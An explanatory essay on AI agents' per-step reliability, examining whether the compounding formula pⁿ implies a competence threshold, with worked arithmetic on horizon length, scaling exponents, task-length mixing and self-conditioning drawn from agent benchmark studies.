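# Per-step reliability and the apparent competence threshold of AI agents

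## Agents, steps and the claim of a competence floor

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act through tools, receive the results and continue until the task ends. A language model by itself only produces text. Given some text, it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and a program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. People use agents for tasks that take many steps in a row, such as fixing software bugs, searching the web and making bookings.

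An agent's per-step reliability, p, is the probability that it does a step correctly, given that it did the earlier ones correctly. If a task requires every step to be correct, the probability of finishing it shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, even when p is only slightly below one. A modest difference in p could therefore separate an agent that almost never finishes from one that usually does. Some researchers infer that agents have a competence floor, a level of model ability below which an agent almost never completes a given kind of task.

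### The model, the scaffold and the step

A user might ask a flight-booking agent for the cheapest morning flight to Oslo with a checked bag. The model cannot open an airline's website, but it can write a request in an agreed format, such as a search with two airports and a date. The surrounding program, called the scaffold or agent harness, runs the search and adds the results to the text the model sees next. The model then writes another request, and so on until it reports that it has finished. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, reports that most current scaffolds follow ReAct, a 2023 design that cycles through a written thought, an action and an observation.

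A scaffold can be quite simple. Terminus-2 is the baseline scaffold for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes it as a ReAct loop with a parser for the model's requests, a command shell and tools for reading and writing files. Terminus-2 also summarises the history of a run before the text becomes too long for the model, and this step can determine whether the run succeeds. With two of the models, the evaluators saw trials in which the summary came too late to leave room for another turn, and they changed the setting. Better judgement by the model would not have prevented those failures. A success rate therefore belongs to a model and a scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines its terms accordingly. Anthropic also separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. For example, an agent may write in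 the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

The definition of a step is less obvious. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also use the example of a flight-booking agent, which plans to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. They treat each step as two operations, retrieving a piece of information and combining it with what the agent already has. Planning is deciding which steps to take, and execution is carrying them out. They count steps separately from turns, since a single exchange with the model may contain several steps.

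Other analysts divide the work into smaller or larger steps. One booking might be six checklist items, thirty tool calls or several thousand tokens. A step is one unit of work that someone can judge right or wrong, and the analyst chooses its size. A value of p is meaningful only once the analyst has made that choice. The task does not fix the number of steps either. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of real-world command-line tasks, finds that the number of commands in its reference solutions does not closely predict the number that eight models issued.

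### The gap between weak and strong models

The idea of a competence floor comes from a very wide spread of scores. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, completes 3.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). *TerminalWorld* lists developers' own Terminal-Bench scores from spring 2026, including 69.4% for Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminus-2 and 82.7% for GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold.

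These figures do not come from one controlled comparison, so small differences between them mean little. When *TerminalWorld* ran both of the stronger models on its own tasks, with the same scaffold and default reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 62.5% and GPT-5.5 reached 53.5%, which reverses their order above. The gap between 3.4% and either model's score is too large to discount in the same way.

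Planning tasks show a similar gap. On TravelPlanner, which requires a multi-day itinerary that meets many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. Albayaydh and colleagues report that stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and that the best combination of such models with external checking programs reached about 65%.

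A score near zero can come from a flawed task rather than a weak agent. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, asked for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests checked for it in a particular place. This explanation is less plausible when a stronger agent regularly passes the tasks that a weaker one fails.

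If there is a competence floor, it lies in what the model can do, and parameter count is only a rough guide to that. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* reports that further training on 15,000 recorded agent runs raised Qwen3-32B's score from 3.4% to 24.3% without changing its parameter count.

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a 2024 podcast interview, Patel's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks. Sholto Douglas, a researcher on Google's Gemini models, disagreed. He thought the problem was "nines of reliability" (99% is two nines, 99.9% is three), because a model that cannot chain tasks with high enough probability does not look like an agent. Progress in agents might therefore follow "more of a step function". GPT-4-class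 models were not good enough, but the next increase in scale might add the missing nine, even if the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces) fell only a little. Patel replied that unreliability over a chain of tasks sounded like the difficulty with long tasks he had described. Douglas agreed, and added that the question had not been studied properly because most academic tests used one problem at a time.

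### The compounding argument

Set out in full, the reasoning has five premises.

1. A task consists of n steps, and every one of them is necessary: a single wrong step means failure.
2. Each step has the same reliability, p.
3. Errors are independent: a slip at one step makes a slip at another neither more nor less likely.
4. The agent cannot repair an error once it has made it.
5. As models grow in scale, p improves smoothly.

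The first four premises give the compounding model, in which end-to-end success, the probability that the agent completes the whole task correctly, is p to the power n. For a long task, this probability stays near zero over most of the range of p and climbs steeply as p approaches one. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) gives the example of ten steps at 90% each, which all succeed only about 35% of the time. With the fifth premise, it follows that as models improve gradually, their success on long tasks rises steeply from near zero.

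Each premise can fail in an ordinary booking. Unlike a wrong date, which ruins the trip, a misread airline review may change nothing, so not every step is necessary. Steps also differ in reliability, since copying an airport code is easier than weighing a low fare against a long layover. An agent that takes "the 6th" to mean the wrong month will get the search, the price comparison and the payment wrong together, so those errors are not independent. The agent may also notice the wrong month on the confirmation page and go back to correct it. Whether it still can depends partly on the airline, because repeating a search is free but replacing a non-refundable booking costs money.

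The premise about scale instead concerns changes from one model to the next, so no amount of evidence about a single agent's runs could establish it.

By the chain rule of probability, the chance of getting all n steps right always equals the chance of getting the first right, times the chance of getting the second right given the first, and so on. If p means reliability given that the earlier steps were correct, the multiplication needs no further assumption, such as independence. Independence matters when someone measures reliability in another way, say on single steps in isolation, and then multiplies the results. Sinha and colleagues, for instance, define step accuracy as the share of cases in which the model updates its state correctly, whether or not the state it started from was correct. That measure matches p only if earlier errors have no effect on later steps.

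None of these writers takes the premises to be true in practice. Sinha and colleagues assume constant accuracy, independence and no self-correction for one illustrative derivation, then test how real models depart from those assumptions. Morris and colleagues note that real workflows have retries, human help and shared outages, which make failures cluster, so the actual success rate can be higher or lower than the formula gives.

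### From missile parts to tokens

The multiplication is much older than language models. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to Germany's V-1 missile in the Second World War. By their account, the first ten missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down in the English Channel, even though the builders had taken great care over the quality of the parts. Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, worked out how this could happen. If a system functions only when all its components function (engineers say that the components are in series), its reliability is the product of theirs.

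Høyland and Rausand add that the rule holds only under special assumptions. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in a software maker's manual, gives an example in which failures are not independent. Two equally strong components suffer the same shock in transport, and if it breaks one, it will probably break the other. If they always fail together, the pair is as reliable as a single component, which is more reliable than the product rule predicts. Something similar could hold for agents. If most errors come from misreading the request, they will be concentrated in a few failed runs, and the other runs will have few or no errors.

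Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, used the compounding rule to argue against language models on 24 March 2023, in his opening statement at the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He also posted the argument in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. If each generated token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is the compounding model with each token as a step. LeCun wrote that training can reduce e but cannot remove the problem, and that fixing it would require models that don't generate text one token at a time. LeCun (2024) still called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture.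 Another of his slide decks, quoted by PPC Land, gives the formula with the qualification "assuming independence of errors".

The usual reply is that models can correct themselves. In the discussion below the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong interim answer, revise it and end up right, so the probability of a wrong answer does not have to rise with every token. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, separates two points that this exchange tends to blur: the algebra is valid, but whether a trained model, working with a program that checks its output, makes independent and unrecoverable errors has to be measured.

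LeCun and Douglas draw opposite conclusions from the same formula. LeCun holds the error rate fixed and lets the answer grow longer, so the chance of success falls toward zero, whereas Douglas holds the task length fixed and lets reliability improve, so working agents arrive rather suddenly. Sinha and colleagues point out that compounding, usually cited as bad news, also means that a small gain in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. The formula doesn't determine which outcome will occur, because that depends on how fast p improves compared with the length of the tasks people want done.

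### Three separate questions

In the interview, Trenton Bricken of Anthropic then connected Douglas's point to a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues on emergent abilities, which researchers report as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. Bricken said that if an answer counts only when the last five tokens are all right, the probabilities of getting each token right multiply, and the ability seems to appear from nowhere when "it was kind of there to begin with". Douglas agreed that one can find a smooth metric instead. The conversation treated three questions as one, though they can have different answers.

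One question is whether the compounding model describes agents at all. That depends on whether reliability stays constant during a run and how often agents correct their mistakes. A weak agent might instead fail because it lacks a skill the task requires, such as reading a table of fare rules. Its reliability on that step would be close to zero, and so would its final score, however careful it was elsewhere. GPT-4's score of 0.6% on TravelPlanner is consistent with either explanation. Many small chances of breaking a constraint could have compounded, or the model may have had no workable way of keeping track of all the constraints at once.

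Even if the arithmetic holds, it does not strictly produce a sharp threshold. The curve of p to the power n is smooth, and an agent does not jump from failing to succeeding at any value of p. Douglas's "step function" is a figure of speech for a steep climb. How steep the climb looks depends on the number of steps and on what the horizontal axis shows, since the same results may rise abruptly against p and gently against training compute or release date. Someone could accept the compounding model in full and still deny that there is a competence floor in any strong sense.

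A threshold, where one appears, may be a property of the agent or of the scoring rule. A grader that gives 1 for a reservation in the database and 0 for anything else gives the same 0 to an agent that failed at the last payment screen and to one that never found the search page. Patel gave a parallel from coding tests. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and its successor solves it once in a hundred, the success rate has improved tenfold, but a test that allows one attempt will probably record zero for both. A finer score would show that progress, but the traveller would still have no reservation, so part of the dispute is about whether finishing the task is an arbitrary thing to measure.

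## The arithmetic of multi-step success

Under the compounding model, an agent that completes each step with probability p completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent with 99% per-step reliability therefore finishes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and about one in 23,000 tasks of a thousand steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". People often misjudge how sharp a threshold this model predicts. The calculations below are the author's own unless a source is named.

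### Horizon length

The formula also works backwards. Instead of fixing the length of a task and asking how often the agent finishes it, one can fix a success rate s and ask how long a task the agent can finish that often. Sinha and colleagues call the answer the horizon length, H. Setting p to the power H equal to s and taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln p = ln s, so

H = ln s / ln p.

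They round the result up to a whole step and usually take s to be 50%. Rounded to the nearest step, the formula gives these lengths (author's arithmetic):

| Per-step reliability | Errors | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 105 |

Cutting the error rate, 1 − p, tenfold lengthens the horizon about tenfold. This is because ln p is very close to −(1 − p) when p is just below one (ln 0.99 is −0.01005), so the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate. The ratio between the two right-hand columns is the same for every p. Tasks an agent finishes nine times in ten are about 15% as long as those it finishes half the time.

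Sinha and colleagues calculate that, near p = 1, a small gain in p extends the 50% horizon by about 0.69 times that gain, divided by the square of the error rate. Going from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. They describe this as sharp growth beyond roughly 80% accuracy, but the formula has no special point at 80%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon whether the agent starts at 80% or at 98%, and on a graph with logarithmic scales for both error and horizon, the relation is almost straight. The curve appears to bend on an ordinary accuracy scale because everything between 99% and 100% falls in the last hundredth of that scale.

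Because of the same relation, progress can look slow on short tests while horizons grow quickly. For the 50% horizon to double from one step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, per-step accuracy p has to rise from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98. Each doubling takes a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

### Counting errors per run

For a long task, pⁿ is very close to exp(−n × error rate). Here, n × error rate is the average number of errors the agent would make over the whole task if it carried on after each one. An agent that averages 2.3 errors per run has a 10% chance of making none. At 0.69 errors per run the chance is 50%, and at 0.105 it is 90%.

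Cutting the error rate tenfold divides that average by ten, which replaces the success rate with its tenth root. On a task of 690 steps, an agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds about once in a thousand runs. At 99.9% it succeeds half the time, and at 99.99% it succeeds 93% of the time. This is the best case for Douglas's remark about nines of reliability. One more nine can turn an agent that looks incapable of a task into one that completes it half the time, though the next nine adds much less.

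If the per-step error rate falls to a tenth, the success rate becomes roughly its tenth root, whatever the number of steps. Qwen3-32B scored 3.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the tenth root of that is 71%, slightly above the 69.4% reported for Claude Opus 4.7. If every task in the benchmark had the same number of steps and the compounding model held, Claude Opus 4.7's per-step error rate would be about a ninth of Qwen3-32B's. Under the same assumptions, the further training that raised Qwen3-32B's score to 24.3% would have cut its error rate by a factor of 2.4. These numbers only illustrate the scale, because the tasks differ in length and the two models' scores are not strictly comparable.

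Expected errors also add up when steps are not equally reliable, so unequal steps make the model only slightly less accurate as long as the errors are added correctly. Averaging the reliabilities gives the wrong answer. If an agent does nine steps at 99% reliability and one at 50%, the average is 94%, which implies that it will finish 54% of the time. The true rate, found by multiplying the ten reliabilities, is 46%. Nearly all of the loss comes from the weak step, and raising that step to 99% would raise the agent's success rate to 90%.

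*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) reports both step accuracy and whole-task accuracy for models that operate phone apps, which allows a rough check of the formula against real results. For a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM 2S, step accuracy stayed roughly flat as tasks grew longer, and was between 64% and 71% for tasks of five and six steps. Raising those figures to the fifth and sixth powers predicts success on 11–18% of five-step tasks and 7–13% of six-step tasks, and the measured rates were 21.3% and 7.6%. The predictions are roughly right, but the extra step should have reduced success by about a third, and the measured drop was nearly two-thirds. Six-step tasks may have been harder in ways that the average step accuracy did not show. The larger PaLM 2L, used without fine-tuning, completed no task longer than five steps.

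### How sharp the rise is

The table shows how much p and the error rate must change for success to rise from 10% to 90% on tasks of different lengths (author's arithmetic).

| Steps in the task | p at 10% success | p at 90% success | Width of the rise in p | Cut in error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 9-fold |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.195 | 20-fold |
| 100 | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 22-fold |
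| 1,000 | 0.9977 | 0.9999 | 0.0022 | 22-fold |

When success is plotted against per-step reliability p, the range of p over which it rises shrinks in inverse proportion to the length of the task. A hundred-step task goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within about two percentage points of reliability, which looks like a sudden jump. The rise looks gradual when success is plotted against the error rate on a logarithmic scale. Success reaches 10% when the agent averages 2.303 errors per run and 90% when it averages 0.105. For a task of n steps, those averages correspond to per-step error rates of 2.303/n and 0.105/n. The ratio of these rates is 21.9 regardless of n, so raising success from 10% to 90% on any long task requires about a 22-fold cut in the error rate.

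Adding steps moves the threshold to a lower error rate, but the climb on this scale is, if anything, gentler than for a single step, where a ninefold cut in the error rate is enough. The curves for different task lengths also overlap a good deal. An agent that finishes 10% of hundred-step tasks finishes 79% of ten-step tasks of the same kind.

Which scale is more informative depends on how models improve. If each new model added the same number of percentage points to p, the cliff would be real, and an agent could cross it in a single release. But p cannot exceed one, so equal gains cannot continue for long. If each new model instead removes a similar share of the remaining errors, progress looks steady on the logarithmic scale. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% then takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate, or four and a half doublings of the horizon. How many months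 that takes is an empirical question.

On a logarithmic scale of per-step error rate, success rises from near zero faster than it approaches 100%, which may explain part of the impression of a floor. Halving the error rate of an agent that succeeds 1% of the time raises its success rate to 10%. Going from 10% to 50% takes a 3.3-fold cut in errors, from 50% to 90% a 6.6-fold cut, and from 90% to 99% more than a tenfold cut. An agent can thus go rather quickly from almost never finishing to sometimes finishing, and then take much longer to become dependable. Early in this climb, it would probably score zero on a test with a few dozen tasks.

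### From error rate to training compute

Douglas's prediction was about scale, so the error rate has to be connected to the compute used in training. Suppose that the error rate falls as compute to the power −b, so that ten times more compute divides it by 10 to the power b. The rise from 10% to 90% then spans a factor of 22 to the power 1/b in compute (author's arithmetic):

| b | Compute for one more nine | Compute for the rise from 10% to 90% |
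|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | 22-fold |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | about 480-fold |
| 0.25 | 10,000-fold | about 230,000-fold |

A tenfold increase in compute would add the missing nine of per-step reliability by itself only if b were about 1. If b is smaller, success rises gradually over a larger range of compute, even though it still equals p to the power n at every point.

These assumptions make success equal to exp(−A/Cᵇ), where C is compute and A is proportional to the number of steps. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses an equivalent formula for strings of tokens, with model size in place of compute. In both versions, a longer task changes only A, which shifts the success curve along a logarithmic axis of compute or model size without changing its shape.

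*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that curves of this form fit ordinary benchmarks well. The researchers ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. On some benchmarks, accuracy accelerated at first as compute grew and flattened later. A plain power law for accuracy can only flatten, but a power law for the negative logarithm of accuracy, which is the formula above, can follow both parts of the curve. When the researchers fitted this formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times more compute, its predictions were off by about two percentage points on average.

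That fit is not evidence for compounding. Several of the twelve benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions, with no chain of actions in which errors could build up, and the same curve describes them. Krajewski and colleagues say they cannot explain why the formula works, and leave open whether it reflects how errors shrink or the mix of easy and hard items.

Measured values of b can be much lower than 0.5. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) fitted the same kind of curve to the Pythia family of open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Under the compounding model, the number of steps affects only A, so the exponent is the same for whole problems and single steps. With one attempt per problem, it was about 0.12. The fit also needed a constant term of about 2, which, if the logarithms are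 natural, would limit success to about 14% regardless of training compute. When a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the constant disappeared and the exponent rose to 0.375. At that value, raising success from 10% to 90% takes about 3,700 times more compute.

Pythia models are small and did not go through the later training stages that make current models useful as agents, so these exponents can't be assumed to hold for current systems. The exponents do show that b = 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption. If exponents for agents are similar, a large jump between two releases would have to come mainly from something other than pretraining compute, such as the training on recorded runs that helped Qwen3-32B.

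A power law for the error rate cannot hold at very low compute, where it would put the error rate above one. The usual alternative is a logistic curve, a symmetrical S-shape in which the odds of getting a step right, p/(1 − p), grow as a power of compute. Raising the success rate on a single step from 10% to 90% takes an 81-fold increase in the odds, from 1/9 to 9. Raising the success rate on a long task from 10% to 90% takes only about a 22-fold increase in the odds on each step. Distances on a logarithmic compute axis are proportional to the logarithms of these factors, and ln 22 divided by ln 81 is 0.70. Compounding therefore narrows the rise by at most 30% on that axis, and most of this narrowing is already present in a ten-step task.

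*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fitted logistic curves to scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks, and published the formulas in advance so that they could be tested on later models. On both, ten times more compute (in terms of the Llama 2 chat models) multiplied the odds by about 2.7. A score that follows such a curve needs roughly 25,000 times more compute to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. If single steps followed the same curve, long tasks made of those steps would need 1,200 times more compute to cover that range. That is a 20 times smaller increase, or about 30% less on a logarithmic scale, but the rise would still be gradual.

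### Benchmarks that mix task lengths

So far every task has had the same number of steps, but a benchmark usually contains both short and long tasks, and its score is an average over them. Suppose that a third of the tasks have 10 steps, a third have 100 and a third have 1,000. The average reaches 10% when the agent makes errors on 11% of its steps, and almost all of its successes are on the short tasks. The average reaches 90% only when the error rate falls to 0.03%, because the agent fails more often on the longest tasks. Raising the score from 10% to 90% therefore requires about a 370-fold cut in the error rate on this benchmark, compared with a 22-fold cut on any one long task. With b = 0.5, the required increase in compute is more than 130,000-fold instead of 480-fold.

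An agent's score is approximately the share of tasks shorter than its horizon. If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one step to 10,000, each tenfold cut in the error rate raises the score by about 25 percentage points over most of the range. The graph is then close to a straight line, with no visible threshold, even though success on each long task follows the lopsided climb described above. If the tasks were all about equally long, the graph would show that climb directly. The shape of a score curve therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the agents.

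Averaging success rates causes the spreading, and averaging their logarithms avoids it. Under the compounding model, the negative logarithm of the success rate on a task is the number of steps times the error rate. Its mean over a benchmark is therefore the average number of steps times the error rate, which falls with compute at the same rate as the error rate itself, however much the task lengths vary. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used a similar measure for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The mean logarithm of the pass rate followed an approximate power law in compute, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's result on part of the set from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also warned that performance on an individual problem may occasionally get worse with scale, so a smooth trend in the average does not guarantee steady improvement on any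 single task. The measure also cannot be computed if an agent fails a task in every trial, as a weak agent may, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Differences between tasks in how hard their steps are can also disguise compounding. Repeated attempts at one question provide a parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − q) to the power k, which is the compounding formula with failures in place of successes. For any one question, that chance shrinks exponentially as k grows. But *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts that over a whole benchmark, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls only as a power of k, because the benchmark contains many extremely difficult questions.

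The same can happen with steps. Suppose an agent's per-step error rate averages 1% but varies between tasks, with many well below the average and a few far above it (an exponential distribution). The agent would complete 50% of hundred-step tasks on average, compared with 37% if every task had an error rate of exactly 1%. On thousand-step tasks it would complete 9%, compared with less than 0.005%. Success across the benchmark would decline slowly with task length, even though errors compounded on each kind of task exactly as the model assumes. A slow decline in benchmark scores therefore does not by itself show that errors fail to compound.

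### The choice of step size

All of these figures for p depend on the size of a step. If an agent completes half its flight bookings, and each booking can be counted as six checklist items, thirty tool calls or 5,000 tokens, its reliability is 89% per checklist item, 97.7% per tool call and 99.986% per token. Grouping m small steps into one large step raises p to the power m and divides n by m, which leaves end-to-end success unchanged.

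How sharp the threshold in p appears also depends on the unit. When p is measured per checklist item, success rises from 10% to 90% between p = 0.68 and p = 0.98, which looks gradual. When p is measured per token, the same rise happens between 0.99954 and 0.99998, which looks abrupt. The factor by which the error rate must fall varies much less: 18 for checklist items, 21 for tool calls and 22 for tokens. An argument for a sharp competence floor based on the narrow range in p therefore relies partly on the choice of a small step.

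This freedom applies only to how an analyst describes a run, not to how a scaffold divides the work. Sinha and colleagues gave models a fixed number of additions and varied how many came in each turn. Qwen3-32B did worse when the additions came in many small turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of intermediate size, although in theory the division should have made no difference. A value of p measured under one division of the work may therefore be wrong for the same model in a scaffold that divides it differently.

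## Whether per-step reliability stays constant during a run

The compounding model assumes that p stays constant throughout a run. An agent might become less reliable as it goes on because it has more text to work through, because later steps are harder, or because the text now contains its own mistakes. Testing this requires tasks with countable steps and a known right answer at each step, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks.

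Measured reliability also depends on which steps researchers count. The hazard rate, 1 − p, is the chance that an agent with no errors so far makes one at the next step. Overall step accuracy is the share of all runs, including those that have already gone wrong, in which the agent does a given step correctly. If any error is fatal, end-to-end success depends only on the hazard rate. Studies often report overall step accuracy instead, which can differ greatly from p.

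### Running sums with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the models the plan and the necessary knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers between −99 and 99. On every turn the researchers supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told all the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

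All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If per-step reliability were constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or less to produce that result (author's arithmetic).

The first turn may be easier than the rest. The total starts at zero, so the first answer is just the number in the dictionary. By turn 15 the total often has three digits, and the model has to find it, look up a new number and add the two. When Sinha and colleagues tested these operations separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when the models had to add supplied numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Multiplying the reliabilities of the separate operations would therefore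 have overestimated accuracy on the combined task.

Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even among models that were near-perfect on the first turn. This supports part of Douglas's argument about scale. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so the larger models' advantage must come from carrying out the same steps more reliably.

In another experiment the researchers put all the words into a single turn and let models reason before answering. They searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that had to answer directly, such as DeepSeek-V3, managed no more than six. Under the compounding model, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet's about one in 1,900 (author's arithmetic). A difference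 of 0.04 percentage points in p would account for the fivefold difference in length between these two models.

These were the leading models of 2025. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn test has a weakness, because a model could in theory add many numbers in parallel rather than in a chain of steps. They repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel, and again found that models needed written reasoning to get beyond the first few steps.

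### Earlier mistakes in the context

In the turn-by-turn version, the accuracy of individual turns fell as runs went on. The researchers judged each update against the model's own previous total, so an error in that total did not make later updates count as wrong. The decline could have come from the text getting longer or from the mistakes in it.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which points to an effect of length. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this second effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to continue text in the most likely way, and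 the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns but still showed self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy dropped when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not show the effect, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may explain this, but so may the removal of the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

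Later work suggests that reasoning models can still be misled by errors in their context. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a problem together with one or two failed solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B scored 65% with no failed solution, 41% with one and 30% with two. The strongest models lost much less. With two failed solutions, GPT-5 fell from 89% to 86% and Gemini 3 Pro from 99% to 95%. Telling a model that the solution was wrong did not restore its accuracy.

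The two sets of results are compatible because the tasks differ in what the model can copy. In the running-sum task, the model gets a new word each turn and can no longer see its earlier reasoning. Cheng and colleagues showed the models failed reasoning about the same problem they had to solve, and in one puzzle the new answers resembled the failed ones in structure. A coding agent making its second attempt at fixing a bug is in a similar position to the models in that study.

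Accuracy on a fresh problem can also be a poor predictor of accuracy after errors. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares models' success on individual problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the text. For Gemma 2 9B, a small older model, the rank correlation between success in the two conditions was 0.30 when the text included two wrong answers and about zero when it included ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a different test, the correlation was 0.52 with two wrong answers.

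Evidence from less artificial agent tasks is weaker. Using published notes on failed runs, Sinha and colleagues estimated that agents had repeated their earlier mistakes in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). They caution that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. Repetition is also ambiguous evidence, because an agent that lacks a necessary skill will keep failing the same way whatever its history contains.

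### When self-conditioning can lower success

Self-conditioning starts only after an error. If that error has already ruined the task, further errors cannot ruin it again.

Suppose two agents are both 99% reliable at each step until they make a mistake. After a mistake, one stays at 99% and the other drops to 50%. On a hundred-step task in which any error is fatal, both succeed 37% of the time. The agent that drops to 50% averages about 19 errors per run, compared with one for the steady agent, and its overall step accuracy is 81% (author's arithmetic). Someone who raised 0.81 to the hundredth power would wrongly conclude that this agent almost never succeeds.

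In the running-sum experiment, too, Sinha and colleagues count a run as successful only if it contains no mistakes, so self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's success rate fell below 50% within 15 turns. The decline must come from first mistakes in runs that had been correct so far, as the text grew longer and the sums harder. For the compounding model, the important measurement is per-step accuracy after an entirely correct history.

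Self-conditioning matters when an agent can still repair its errors, because each error makes others more likely before the agent has fixed it. It also matters when scoring gives credit for correct steps.

### Steps that get harder as the run goes on

A rising hazard rate can have a simpler cause than a deteriorating model. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking mode off. For each record, the model wrote a running count, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to flag it as a duplicate instead. Serval scored these parts separately and calculated a hazard rate for each. The share of runs still free of errors would not have shown whether reliability changed, since it shrinks even when the hazard rate is constant.

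A single p for the whole step would have hidden differences between its parts. Over 20 runs, the hazard rate for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. The error rate for copying and adding stayed at roughly 0.4%, though the data do not rule out a doubling. The model made no mistakes in the running count in 8,000 steps.

Duplicate errors rose largely because the task changed during the run. Codes repeated after 150 or 300 steps could appear only late in the ledger, and the model often missed them. For codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also flagged new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second. By then there were many more old codes to confuse them with, and the text was longer. The experiment cannot separate these two influences,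 and it covers one small model on one task.

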